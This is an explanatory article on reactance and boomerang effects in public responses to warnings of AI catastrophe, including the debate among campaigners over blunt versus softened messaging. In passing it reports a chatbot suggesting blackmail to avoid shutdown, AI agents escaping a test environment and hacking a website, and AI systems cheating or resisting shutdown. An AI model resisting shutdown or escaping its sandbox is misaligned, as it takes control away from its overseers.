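# Psychological Reactance and Boomerang Effects from Alarmist AI Warnings

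## What reactance and boomerang effects are

Psychological reactance is the motivation to restore a freedom that a person feels someone is threatening or taking away. A boomerang effect occurs when a message shifts people's opinions or behaviour in the direction opposite to the one it urged, compared with people who did not receive it. Psychologists have studied boomerang effects since the 1950s and reactance since the 1960s, mostly with messages about alcohol, smoking, vaccines and consumer products. People now cite both ideas when arguing about AI catastrophe warnings, which are public messages that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity. Some people who hear such a warning conclude that the speaker is manipulating them or selling something, and those who worry about AI disagree about whether the alarm itself causes this reaction.

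A case from September 2026 shows the difficulty. Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that AI firms were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", as Constantin reported in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (2026). Within days a journalist answered him in her newsletter. Kat Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, described apocalyptic announcements as "a tried-and-true way to build market hype" and to steer regulation. She remarked that Coxon had not specified how AI would kill anyone, and she put his time at Anthropic at about six weeks, or a few months at most. (Coxon's own account, in Constantin's report, was roughly four months there and about three years in AI research at OpenAI and Anthropic together.)

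Tenbarge clearly rejected the warning, but it is less clear why. She may have resented the pressure, thought the claim was exaggerated, or distrusted the people making it. The article also doesn't show whether the warning changed her opinion, since she may have already held the same view. Psychologists have separate names for these possibilities, and reactance is the oldest worked-out theory among them.

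### Brehm's theory

The American psychologist Jack Brehm published the theory of reactance in 1966. *Don't Tread on Me* (Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues, 2026), a handbook chapter on sixty years of reactance research, restates his two starting assumptions. The first is that people believe they are free to do and think certain things. The second is that when something threatens or removes one of those freedoms, they often want it back, even if they had little wish to use it. Later researchers divided the process into a sequence: a freedom, a threat to it, the state of reactance, and the restoration of the freedom.

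A person has a freedom in Brehm's sense only if they know about it and feel able to exercise it. The freedom can concern behaviour, such as drinking or driving, or opinion. Fransen, Smit and Verlegh (2015), in *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion*, list the freedom to hold an attitude, to change it, and not to commit to any position. A warning about AI can threaten this last freedom for a listener who has no settled view. They may resent the warning, even if they disagree with none of it, because the speaker seems to demand an immediate verdict.

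A ban eliminates a freedom, while anything that makes the freedom harder to exercise threatens it. *When Visual Communication Backfires*, a paper on climate appeals in Switzerland, identifies attempted persuasion as the threat that most interests communication researchers. Brehm expected more reactance when the threat is severe and when the intention to persuade is obvious. He also thought that people feel more threatened by a source who has power over them or speaks as an expert. This is a problem for AI researchers, because their expertise is the main reason to listen to them. The threat need not be hostile. People can experience reactance to advice that is in their own interest or to a favour they feel pressed to return, and they can experience it on someone else's behalf.

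Reactance is the resulting urge to get the freedom back. Brehm proposed that it grows with the share of a person's freedoms under threat and is strongest when the lost freedom met a need that nothing else could meet. Rosenberg and colleagues note that researchers have hardly tested either idea.

People then try to restore the freedom. They can do the forbidden thing, as some American college students did when they drank more after the legal drinking age rose from 18 to 21 and made them under age again. They can also adopt or harden the opposite opinion. If neither is open to them, they can act indirectly, for instance by watching friends drink. They can also attack the competence, motives or character of whoever made the threat, which psychologists call source derogation. Someone who hears an AI catastrophe warning might use chatbots more, decide that AI is harmless, or call the speaker a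 fraud. Only the first two are boomerang effects, because someone can call the speaker a fraud and stay just as worried about AI. When every attempt to restore the freedom fails, people may give up and feel helpless, and the reactance then fades.

One of the best-known demonstrations of reactance followed a 1972 ban on phosphate laundry detergents in Dade County, Florida, which includes Miami. According to *Counterfinality*, residents smuggled the detergents in from neighbouring counties or bought them in vast quantities. The researcher Michael Mazis then asked people in Miami, and a comparison group in Tampa, how well phosphate detergents cleaned clothes. Miami residents rated them higher. Mazis attributed this to reactance, arguing that the ban had made the detergents more attractive.

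The comparison with Tampa makes this better evidence than an anecdote, though people weren't randomly assigned to the two cities. But *Counterfinality* offers a different explanation for the same ratings. It proposes that people judge a means to be more effective when it harms another of their goals, much as patients may trust a medicine more because it tastes bad. Both explanations fit the ratings. To find out whether reactance caused them, a researcher needs evidence of the state itself, and for almost forty years nobody had a good way to get it.

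### How researchers measure it

Brehm thought no one could measure reactance directly. Early researchers inferred it from its supposed results, such as boomerang effects or a new liking for the forbidden object. This made the theory hard to test, because the same observation served as both the sign of reactance and its consequence.

Communication researchers James Dillard and Lijiang Shen proposed a way to measure reactance in 2005. They compared four models of what it consists of, and the data favoured the one they called the intertwined model. In this model, reactance is a combination of anger and negative thoughts so closely linked that neither works as a measure alone. The negative thoughts are mainly counterarguments that a person thinks of while reading or listening.

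Researchers measure the perceived threat to freedom separately from anger and negative thoughts, because in the theory the threat comes first. *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video*, a web trial with 4,013 participants, reprints the four freedom-threat items from Dillard and Shen. Participants rate how much they agree that the message threatened their freedom to choose, and that it tried to make a decision for them, manipulate them, and pressure them. For anger, they rate how irritated, annoyed, aggravated and angry the message made them, and for negative thoughts, whether their thoughts were mostly unfavourable, negative or bad.

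Dillard and Shen had measured the thoughts more slowly, by having participants write down what had occurred to them. Large trials have moved to rating scales, and *Reactance to Social Authority in Entertainment-Education Media*, the protocol for one such trial, cites its sample size as the reason. But a participant who finds a message about human extinction convincing and dreadful might well report "bad" thoughts, and the scale can't distinguish those from objections.

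To get a single score, many researchers standardise anger and negative thoughts and then average them:

reactance = ½ × [(anger − mean anger) / SD of anger + (negative thoughts − mean negative thoughts) / SD of negative thoughts]

*Two Sides of the Same Quip*, a study of humorous appeals, used this method with seven-point scales. Mean anger was 2.78, with a standard deviation (SD, the usual measure of how widely answers spread) of 1.57. The mean for negative thoughts was 3.12 (SD 1.55). A participant who answered 5 on both would be 1.41 standard deviations above average in anger and 1.21 above average in negative thoughts, for a reactance score of about 1.3. Because the average score in every study is set to zero, these scores can rank people within one study but can't show that one study's audience was angrier than another's.

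The measure has held up fairly well. Fransen and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 reactance studies that supported the intertwined model. *Pushing Reactance Theory* (Zhou, Li and Dillard, 2025) reports an online experiment on advice, with 955 participants. The data fitted a two-step process, in which the threat produces reactance and reactance produces resistance, better than its logical alternatives.

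People also differ in trait reactance, a stable tendency to resist being told what to do or think. Researchers usually measure it with the 14-item Hong Psychological Reactance Scale, which includes statements such as "regulations trigger a sense of resistance in me" and "I find contradicting others stimulating". Younger people tend to score higher than older ones. In an experiment that Rosenberg and colleagues describe, a message presenting COVID-19 vaccination as mandatory produced more reactance than one presenting it as voluntary, but only among people high in trait reactance.

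Some researchers doubt that the trait is real. Brehm himself, writing with Anca Miron in 2006, objected that such scales explain little and may only measure how much negative emotion a person generally feels. Others have found that high scorers do not respond consistently to messages designed to provoke them. So it would be rash to assume that someone who replies to an AI warning with hostility does so because they are contrary by nature.

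### Pushed, unconvinced or suspicious

Reactance is one of at least three reasons people reject warnings, and people arguing about AI warnings often fail to distinguish between them.

A warning can lose credibility because the listener judges its claim exaggerated, even if the listener does not feel pressured or suspicious of anyone. *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) is close to a pure example. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry's claims, told readers not to worry about human extinction by 2030 and called such scenarios fantasies. Yet he defended Coxon against what he described as attempts at character assassination, including false statements about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic. He also valued the thread as testimony about what people inside the companies believe. Marcus thinks AI carries many real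 risks, but he does not accept this one on this timetable.

Rejection of this kind may also be correct. Dillard, Meczkowski and Yang (2018), in *Defensive Reactions to Threatening Health Messages*, surveyed 849 Americans during the 2014 Ebola cases in Dallas. They had planned to study denial as one defence against frightening news, but left it out of that survey because people who saw virtually no chance of catching Ebola were right. Researchers can't consult a public health agency to find out whether people who dismiss warnings of AI catastrophe are right too. A researcher who codes every such dismissal as a defensive reaction has assumed that they are wrong.

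Suspicion of a persuader's motive is distinct from reactance. The marketing scholars Marian Friestad and Peter Wright coined the term "persuasion knowledge" for what people believe about how and why others try to influence them. People use these beliefs to discount messages. Most adults know, for example, that advertisers use babies and puppies to stir up emotion. Once viewers recognise the tactic, they interpret the puppy differently and may start looking for what the advertiser wants. Fransen and colleagues report that people deceived by one advertisement become sceptical of unrelated advertisements from other companies. Someone who has seen years of inflated technology marketing could hear "this product may end the world" as another boast about the product's power.

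These routes call for different replies. Coxon told the news site Axios that he had left Anthropic two months before his equity would have vested, so he no longer gained from a higher valuation of the company. That is a reasonable answer to a listener who suspects a sales pitch, but it doesn't give Marcus the better evidence he wants for the claim. A listener who feels pushed might respond to gentler wording, which would do little to persuade Marcus or the suspicious listener.

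In practice the routes overlap, and so do the scales that measure them. One of the four freedom-threat items is that the message "tried to manipulate me", and a person who suspects a hidden motive will agree with it whether or not they feel any loss of freedom. The scales for source derogation have a similar flaw. Dillard and colleagues also showed 311 people a video about skin cancer and tanning beds, then questioned them one to three weeks later. Their derogation items were all about exaggeration, such as the claim that messages about tanning are "blown out of proportion". They eventually merged derogation, denial and counterarguing into one factor, which they named contesting. From both studies, they concluded that defensive reactions tend to occur together but are not a single phenomenon.

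One of these routes can also lead to another. Climate Matters' *When communication meets reactance* describes a German experiment by Laura Bilfinger and colleagues, who compared appeals to change personal behaviour, such as taking the bus, with appeals to support public policies. Readers found the personal appeals more threatening to their autonomy. They also rated the senders of those appeals lower on expertise, integrity and benevolence, whether the senders were scientists or activists. Feeling pushed can therefore make people distrust a speaker. The experiment also gives some reason to expect less reactance to AI catastrophe warnings than to health campaigns, since most of these warnings ask governments and companies to act and ask listeners to give up very little. That is an inference from climate messages, though, and a blunt speaker can still seem to dictate an opinion.

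Tenbarge's article best fits suspicion of a motive. She names the profit she thinks the industry is after, and the remark about Coxon's short tenure is source derogation that supports this suspicion. The article also shows some plain disbelief. She complains that such proclamations terrorise the public, which is an objection to causing fear rather than to being told what to think. To call her reply reactance, a psychologist would need to know whether she felt that Coxon was trying to make up her mind for her.

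### Rejection, boomerang and divergence

Why people reject a warning is a separate question from how their opinions change after reading it. A hypothetical experiment helps distinguish the possible outcomes. Suppose researchers randomly divide a large sample into four groups. The control group reads nothing about AI, and each of the other three reads a different warning. Everyone then rates their concern about AI from 0 to 100. Each group is split equally between supporters of two political parties, and in the control group both parties' supporters average 50.

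| Group | Average concern | Further finding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 50 | Both parties at 50 | Baseline |
| Warning A | 50 | Readers rate the message as not credible | Rejection without reversal |
| Warning B | 44 | Both parties at 44 | Boomerang effect |
| Warning C | 55 | One party at 60, the other at 50 | Divergence |

Readers of Warning A disbelieved it, and some may have disliked its author, but they are as concerned about AI as they would have been without it. This is rejection without reversal, in which people disbelieve a message or dislike its source but keep their own opinion. Angry comments under an article are at most evidence of this, because they show that some readers disliked the message but not what those readers would have thought without it.

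Warning B's readers are six points less concerned than people who read nothing, so its author would have done better to stay silent. The control group is needed to show that the warning caused the difference. If concern had fallen from 56 to 50 over a month in the warned group, and by the same amount in the control group, the cause would be something in the news and not the warning. Group size also matters. If answers have a standard deviation of 25, the standard error of the difference between two groups of *n* people is 25 × √(2/*n*), which is 5 points for groups of 50 and 2.5 points for groups of 200. Researchers usually want a difference of about two standard errors before they take it seriously, so six points would be enough with 200 people per group but not with 50.

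Warning C is the easiest case to misread. It raised concern among one party's supporters from 50 to 60 and left the other party's supporters at 50, the same as their counterparts in the control group. A pollster who saw only the ten-point gap might report a backlash in the unmoved party, but a boomerang effect there would require concern to fall below 50. The warning raised concern overall. The new gap can still cause political trouble, because an issue on which the parties differ is harder to legislate on.

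Averages can also hide a boomerang effect. If half of Warning A's readers had risen to 56 and the other half had dropped to 44, the group would still average 50. Researchers therefore analyze subgroups, divided by party or trait reactance, but the more subgroups they check, the more likely they are to find a drop that is due to chance.

A boomerang effect does not prove reactance. Warning B's readers may have been angry at being told what to think, or they may have found the arguments so weak that they concluded no better ones exist, which would lower their concern without any anger. To tell these apart, the researchers would need the freedom-threat, anger and thought items as well as the 0 to 100 scale. Reactance also often occurs without a boomerang effect. The communication scholar Chelsea Ratcliff, whose 2021 review is summarised in Climate Matters, describes a spectrum of outcomes that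 includes plain rejection and avoiding the message.

### The warnings at issue

Most of the argument has been about three sets of warnings. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The insider warnings of September 2026 began with Coxon's resignation. Constantin reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, then wrote that the company's staff earnestly believe AI could kill all humans, and that he put the chance at more than 10 percent within a decade.

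## Do blunt warnings help or hurt? The dispute among people worried about AI

People who worry about AI had been arguing for years over whether to speak as Coxon did. Most of them want governments to restrict AI development and think this will require public support. Some think that talk of extinction repels people, or at least fails to make them act, and that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead. Others think that audiences notice hedging and embarrassment, and trust speakers who say plainly what they fear.

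### The case for talking about something else

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest argument against leading with extinction. Philip Trippenbach and Isabella Scala work at the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now focus on AI safety, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026). They accept that AI could cause human extinction, and they want policies that prevent it. They argue that politicians respond to problems that voters rank as important, while lobbyists and officials settle the rest among themselves. In June 2025 Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland), and respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

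Trippenbach and colleagues argue that years of prominent warnings have not changed this. Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement, but stayed very low throughout. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported that Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot.

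They explain the failure with three psychological barriers:

- People avoid reminders of their own death, and when a message forces one on them they tend to dismiss it and cling harder to what they already believe.
- People underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster feels unrealistic.
- People engage with information they can connect to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

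None of these barriers is reactance. Someone who recoils from the thought of death has not lost a freedom, so adding "but decide for yourself" to the warning would do little for them, though changing the warning's subject might help. Trippenbach and colleagues concede that they borrowed these principles from other fields and have no direct experimental evidence that they apply to AI warnings.

They also address the counterexample of *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that affected public opinion even though its subject was mass death. They answer that viewers knew the pictures of Hiroshima, and that millions still remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. That may be right, but it weakens the argument from death avoidance, because these viewers could evidently face the subject once they could picture it. The lack of a personal reference point then looks like the more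 important barrier, and events can remove it. When a reporter at Fortune (2026) asked why Coxon's thread had spread further than earlier warnings, one explanation was the recent news that OpenAI's agents had escaped their closed test environment and hacked the website Hugging Face. Another was Coxon's "authoritative confidence", which the opposing camp could cite as support for its view.

### What the message test measured

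On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people in the United States to learn which would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three for each of six themes: children, existential risk (here, mainly human extinction), inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each respondent answered 15 questions. In each question, they saw four randomly drawn messages and picked the most and the least compelling.

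This technique, called maximum difference scaling (MaxDiff), is useful because it forces people to choose between messages. On ordinary rating scales, people tend to rate everything highly, which makes messages hard to tell apart.

Messages about jobs did best. Messages about children also did well, and their results varied least from one message to another. Weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle. Respondents more often picked the messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk as least compelling, and existential risk ranked last. It was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, though 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth of six.

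The paper puts the scores in charts, and its text gives the order of the themes without the margins between them. The text does explain where zero lies: a message scores zero when people pick it as best and as worst about equally often. That fits the simplest MaxDiff score:

score = ("most compelling" picks − "least compelling" picks) / number of times the message appeared

Each message appeared about 3,500 times (1,063 × 15 × 4 / 18), which is plenty for a ranking. But respondents chose exactly one "most" and one "least" in every question, so the scores of all 18 messages must average roughly zero, and some will be negative even if every message persuades everybody.

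Suppose there are two cases in which respondents see three messages, including one about extinction, and judge their own reactions accurately. In the first case, all three messages raise their concern about AI. In the second, the extinction message lowers it.

| Message | Change in concern, case 1 | Change in concern, case 2 | MaxDiff score in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | +12 | +4 | +1 |
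| Weapons | +8 | 0 | 0 |
| Extinction | +4 | −4 | −1 |

The scores are identical in both cases, but only the second contains a boomerang effect. The test can show that people find a jobs message more compelling than an extinction message, but not that the extinction message backfires, because the researchers had no group that read nothing and did not measure anyone's concern about AI after a single message. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that a popular movement built on catastrophic risk would probably be difficult to create, "or even counterproductive", but their test supports only the claim that it would be difficult.

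Their own survey figures also suggest that people's concerns about AI compete with each other more than they put people off. About 60 percent of people in various polls say they are concerned about losing control of AI. In Seismic's five-country survey, 57 percent were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60 percent about its effect on relationships. People seem to worry about loss of control roughly as often as about jobs or relationships when a pollster asks about it, but to put it last when they have to choose.

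The ranking has other weaknesses. Three messages are a small sample of what a campaigner could say on a theme, and one bad message can lower the average a lot. Respondents strongly disliked one mental health message, a short story about an AI therapist that left the speaker doubting what was real, which lowered the theme's score. Without that message, mental health would have scored about zero. Better-written messages might have raised the score for extinction too, although in the study the theme mattered more than the style.

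People may also be poor judges of what would move them. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes a survey-based study by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang of how people respond to forecasts that "transformative AI" would arrive as early as 2026 or as late as 2060. Earlier dates made respondents slightly more worried about their jobs but did not significantly change their views on government safety nets. The study varied the date, not the subject, so it doesn't contradict the MaxDiff ranking, but it suggests that even the top-ranked theme may shift few opinions about policy.

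YouTube views suggest the opposite of the ranking, at least for attention. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, told an audience of creators about a video on an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid a shutdown. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail he had found deep in Anthropic's paper, and that it then reached 10 million views. This fits the view of Trippenbach and colleagues, who expect a bold message to catch people's attention first and be dismissed afterwards, because view counts measure only attention.

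### Marcus and the money

Gary Marcus also thinks that end-of-the-world talk has made matters worse, but he blames the response of venture capitalists, who he says put billions more into the leading AI companies with each new alarm. He argues that a decade of such talk has made those companies richer and more powerful, and that this concentration of power is itself dangerous. He rejects the idea that the warnings go unheard, calling the people who issue them "fabulous at getting publicity" and nearly as good at raising money. He adds that the safety research they funded has produced no demonstrated solution to the core problem.

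This is close to the opposite of reactance, because the investors in Marcus's account believed the part of the warning about how powerful AI will be. If he is right, a message could persuade the public and still do harm, and no survey of listeners would detect the harm.

The causal claim is hard to establish, though. Investors had other reasons to buy into AI companies over the same decade, mainly that the products improved and people paid for them. To separate these explanations, someone would have to show that investment followed the warnings more closely than it followed new models and sales. Marcus's argument overlaps with the suspicion that the companies spread the warnings as publicity, but it doesn't depend on it, since sincere people could enrich the companies by accident.

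### The case for saying it plainly

Nate Soares argued for bluntness in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), which he posted on the forum LessWrong and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website about three months before his book with Yudkowsky came out. He thinks listeners will treat a belief in AI danger as shameful if the speaker does, and are more likely to take the danger seriously if the speaker treats it as an obvious and serious threat.

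In one of his anecdotes, he had urged the other guests at a dinner with an elected official to speak their minds. They still softened their message, and their boldest warning was that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official was already more alarmed than they had dared to sound, and replied with a much bigger worry, that AI systems could improve themselves and wipe out humanity, starting perhaps within three years.

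Soares also drew on a dispute over SB 1047, a California bill that, as he summarises it, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. The legislature passed a weakened version, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. A friend who had helped write the bill concluded that Soares's advice had been dead wrong, since a slightly milder bill might have survived. Soares pointed instead to how national politicians talked about AI regulation. Senator Ted Cruz warned that it would put America behind China, and J.D. Vance said it would entrench the existing technology companies. Neither treated it as a response to a threat to everyone's life. Soares wrote that "people can often tell when you're being fishy," and he thought the politicians' reaction was natural because people who really expected everyone to die would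 hardly ask for annual paperwork.

He admitted that this history fitted both views. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the post asked him whose vote a stronger bill would have won, given that AI companies and venture capitalists had lobbied against the weak one. Soares replied that he remembered expecting a blunter bill to be less likely to pass but better for public debate, though he said this could be hindsight. His dispute with the drafters is therefore partly about aims, since they wanted a law that year and he wanted politicians to understand why anyone thought a law was necessary.

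His newest evidence was the reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which, he wrote, "Eliezer and I do not mince words". They asked about seven national security professionals for an endorsement; five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Friends of friends with no stake in the subject also responded well. The friend from SB 1047 was surprised by the response, but cautioned that success in 2025 doesn't show that bluntness would have worked in 2023.

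The endorsements make it hard to argue that accomplished people recoil from the subject, but they are weak evidence about everyone else. Most of the famous people the authors emailed cold didn't reply, and most elected officials and people working in AI declined to comment, so those who disliked the book may have stayed quiet. People who agree to read a whole book are also a different audience from people who see one sentence in an online survey.

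A pilot study that Noah Wilson reported on the Effective Altruism Forum offers a little evidence from ordinary readers. After reading a three-minute explanation of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, 52 percent said they were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 56 percent said they were moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. Participants were judging how their own views had changed, and they may have given the answers they thought the researcher wanted. Still, one would expect lower numbers if the subject alone drove most people away.

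### Plain content and overbearing tone

Soares says in a footnote that "courage" refers to the content of a message, not its tone, and he accepts that apparent arrogance and overconfidence annoy people and can cause a backlash. In the comments, he approves of saying "On my model, this is your most likely cause of death," but disapproves when someone who mainly fears superintelligence says that we can all agree it would be bad if terrorists used AI to make bioweapons.

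Another commenter noticed that Soares's good examples are statements in the first person. The speaker says what they think and leaves listeners free to disagree, whereas a speaker who says "We can all agree" presumes that listeners already do. The milder claim may therefore pose a greater freedom threat than a prediction of the end of the world, which a speaker can make without giving orders.

But some of Soares's other advice is hard to reconcile with this. He suggests asking a dismissive listener what they think they know "that the Nobel laureates and the lab heads" don't. This pressures the listener to defer to experts, which on Brehm's theory adds to the threat to their freedom. The question may silence them without changing their mind.

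Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected to acting as if a belief were obvious when the audience doesn't find it so. Listeners may wonder whether the speaker thinks they are stupid, and it becomes harder for them to say that the belief isn't obvious to them and ask for reasons. He advised people to state their fears plainly while signalling which parts they expect the listener to doubt. Soares largely agreed, and said nobody should condescend or pretend something is obvious.

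The dispute is therefore over which subject a campaigner should lead with. Neither Soares nor Shlegeris was defending commands such as "you must", and Trippenbach and colleagues weren't attacking such commands. Either side can use research on forceful wording to phrase its message, but that research can't settle which message to send.

### Is message testing manipulation?

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, belongs to neither camp and objects to the testing itself. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (2026), he criticises organisations for "surveying the public to find whatever messages will turn people against AI". He writes that he respects people who sincerely fear human extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them. When he hears an argument against AI, he considers whether the people making it hold a consistent position or are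 promoting whatever will sway the public at that moment.

Ng was referring to a large study by a British group, which he did not name. He said it found that the extinction message had largely failed, that warfare and the environment worked better, and that job losses and harm to children moved people to act. Much of this matches the findings of Trippenbach and colleagues, but the environment was not one of their six themes, so he may have been describing different research. He compared the result to the fear of nuclear power, which he says oil companies spent years creating and which led to millions of early deaths from dirtier fuels.

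Campaigners can reasonably discount Ng's respect for sincere people, since he is glad that the extinction argument failed. He has also taken a side in the political fight by supporting a White House proposal to override state laws that limit AI development. But his objection doesn't depend on his motives, and others had made it before him. According to a summary in the newsletter Ben's Bites, the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt criticised two earlier groups, Campaign for AI Safety and Existential Risk Observatory, for testing which phrases frightened which voters. "Dangerous AI" worked better on Republicans and "superintelligent AI" on Democrats.

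The best reply to Ng is in a paper that Trippenbach and colleagues published before he wrote. They found the public's worries about jobs and children through surveys and focus groups rather than inventing them, and asking people what troubles them is an ordinary part of politics. They argue that if nobody mobilises the public, a well-funded technology lobby will decide the matter. The policies that would follow include safety testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. These would help prevent chatbots from harming teenagers, and governments could extend them to catastrophic risks. Trippenbach and colleagues compare this to environmental policy, in which separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into one agenda, but they warn that politicians could stop at age limits for chatbots.

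They published this plan openly, in a paper under their own names. The Pro-Human AI Coalition, an alliance of more than 50 organisations, also openly lists campaigns on "messaging proven to move people from concern to action" among the activities on its website.

Campaigners shouldn't have to speak only about the danger they fear most. Someone can honestly oppose both job losses and extinction and choose to mention job losses first. The reply is weaker on how campaigners should use the stories they pick. Trippenbach and colleagues explain that vivid cases, such as Raine's death, lead people to think such events are more common than they may be. Yet they recommend stories of this kind for raising the importance of AI, "regardless of how common they may be". A campaigner who knows that a story will mislead people about how common such events are, and uses it partly for that reason, is doing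 something close to what Ng describes.

### How softening can create suspicion

A campaigner who warns about job losses instead of extinction may well provoke less reactance at first. But if listeners learn why the campaigner chose jobs, they may see the message as a tactic and distrust the next warning too.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a jobs message raises support for regulation by 6 points and a blunt extinction message raises it by 2. If half the audience for the jobs message later learns the reason for it, and support among those people then falls by 10 points, the average gain is 6 − (0.5 × 10) = 1 point, which is less than the extinction message achieved. If their support falls by only 4 points, the average gain is 4 and the jobs message is still ahead. None of the evidence above measures this drop, so the calculation can't show which strategy is better.

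Discovery is likely because the plans are public, critics such as Ng publicise them, and newspapers cover the campaigns. Campaigners may also reveal the tactic themselves. Soares worries about advocates who talk to members of Congress only about bioweapons and return a year later to say that everyone is going to die. He thinks this uses up credibility they will need. In his thread, Coxon said that many AI executives and senior researchers also "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private. A reader who believes him has reason to doubt the next reassuring statement from an AI company, and perhaps the next measured warning.

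Campaigners can reduce the danger by being open about their larger fears from the start. In the comments on *A case for courage*, a former worker at PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, described one way to do this. The group protested that Google DeepMind had broken safety commitments it made at a summit in Seoul. The signs and speeches made this current, specific complaint, and also gave extinction as a major reason for caring about it.

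### Where the camps disagree about the facts

Some of the quarrel is about honesty, and data won't settle it. But the two camps also make different predictions.

People worried about AI disagree about whether an extinction warning lowers concern compared with no warning, or only raises it less than a warning about jobs would. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that such warnings can backfire, while Soares expects people to respond well. Researchers would need an experiment with an unwarned control group to settle the question.

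They also disagree about whether people who join over jobs or children go on to support measures against catastrophe. The environmental movement gives some reason to hope they do. The former PauseAI worker had expected this too, since some people become vegan for the environment and later accept the moral case, but gave up on the idea after about a year. PauseAI had persuaded the organisers of Artists Against Generative AI, a Facebook group with 80,000 members, to share its material, but got no response. Copyright campaigns also drew little attention. This is one group's experience, and it didn't involve the two themes that did best in the message test. To answer the question properly, researchers would need to follow recruits and record what they support a year later.

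People worried about AI also disagree about what has already made others more receptive. A commenter on Soares's post thought that opinion in Washington had shifted almost entirely because AI systems had become more capable. Soares gave more credit to blunt advocates and to demonstrations of AI systems cheating or resisting shutdown, and said that congressional staff had been receptive since the summer of 2023. Any shift in opinion in September 2026 is similarly hard to explain. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) noted that Americans had been souring on AI over jobs, power bills and data centres long before extinction entered the mainstream conversation, so a rise in concern after Coxon's thread may not have been caused by it.

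Finally, they disagree about whether listeners can tell when a speaker is softening a warning, and about how much trust the speaker loses if listeners notice. Soares believes listeners can often tell. Researchers could test this by giving one random group a plain warning and another a hedged version of it, then telling half of each group what the speaker privately believes.

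## The suspicion that AI warnings are industry publicity

Some listeners distrust AI warnings, whether plain or hedged, because they think the people issuing them profit from AI. But when Tenbarge shared a sceptical thread about Coxon on Instagram, some of her followers said they couldn't see what an industry would gain by saying it might cause human extinction. The usual answer draws on an idea that predates the 2026 warnings.

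### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in a February 2021 Medium essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*. It refers to "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Critics do this when they accept a company's inflated claims about what its technology can do and present those abilities as a menace, which helps to advertise the technology.

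Vinsel has mainly complained about scholars. *Start Where the Pain Is*, NEPC's summary of his 2024 essay, describes his objection to progressive academics who deplore the harm technology does but prefer to study the latest hyped inventions, which few people use yet. People inside the industry liked the word too. On Twitter, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, recommended Vinsel's 2021 essay as an "excellent paper" about work that magnifies "the imagined dangers of a new technology" (LeCun, 2023). Meta was building AI, so he had a stake in calling its dangers imaginary.

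Others have since used "criti-hype" to criticise the companies themselves. Vice introduced a podcast with Vinsel by remarking that people say a technology could ruin us all "when they're selling something". By October 2026 a British campaigner, Ioan Marc Jones, was defining criti-hype as the use of "hyperbolic self-criticism to promote the power of tech". Jones accuses the sellers of exaggerating for gain, which is a more serious charge than the gullibility Vinsel saw in academics, and it needs evidence about what the sellers want and what they get.

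### How a warning could make money

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A product that could end the world must be extraordinarily powerful.
2. Investors and business customers pay for power, so the warning raises the company's value.
3. If someone is going to build the product anyway, careful people should build it before careless ones do.
4. Governments should therefore leave the work to a few careful firms and keep others out.

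Critics who say the warnings are meant to attract investment are accusing AI companies of advertising, and some go further and accuse them of seeking protection from competitors.

For most products, a warning of danger would be poor publicity. In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist and author Cal Newport imagines Ford publishing a slick report which warns that its pickup trucks may burst into flames, and that it can do nothing while "less cautious" carmakers exist. He finds this absurd and accuses AI companies of the same behaviour, which he calls "doom trolling". But catching fire only makes a truck worse, whereas an AI system able to outwit everyone who tried to stop it would probably also be good at office work, so its danger and usefulness could come from the same ability. However, the warnings also describe a system nobody can control, which weakens the sales pitch because no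 customer wants such a system.

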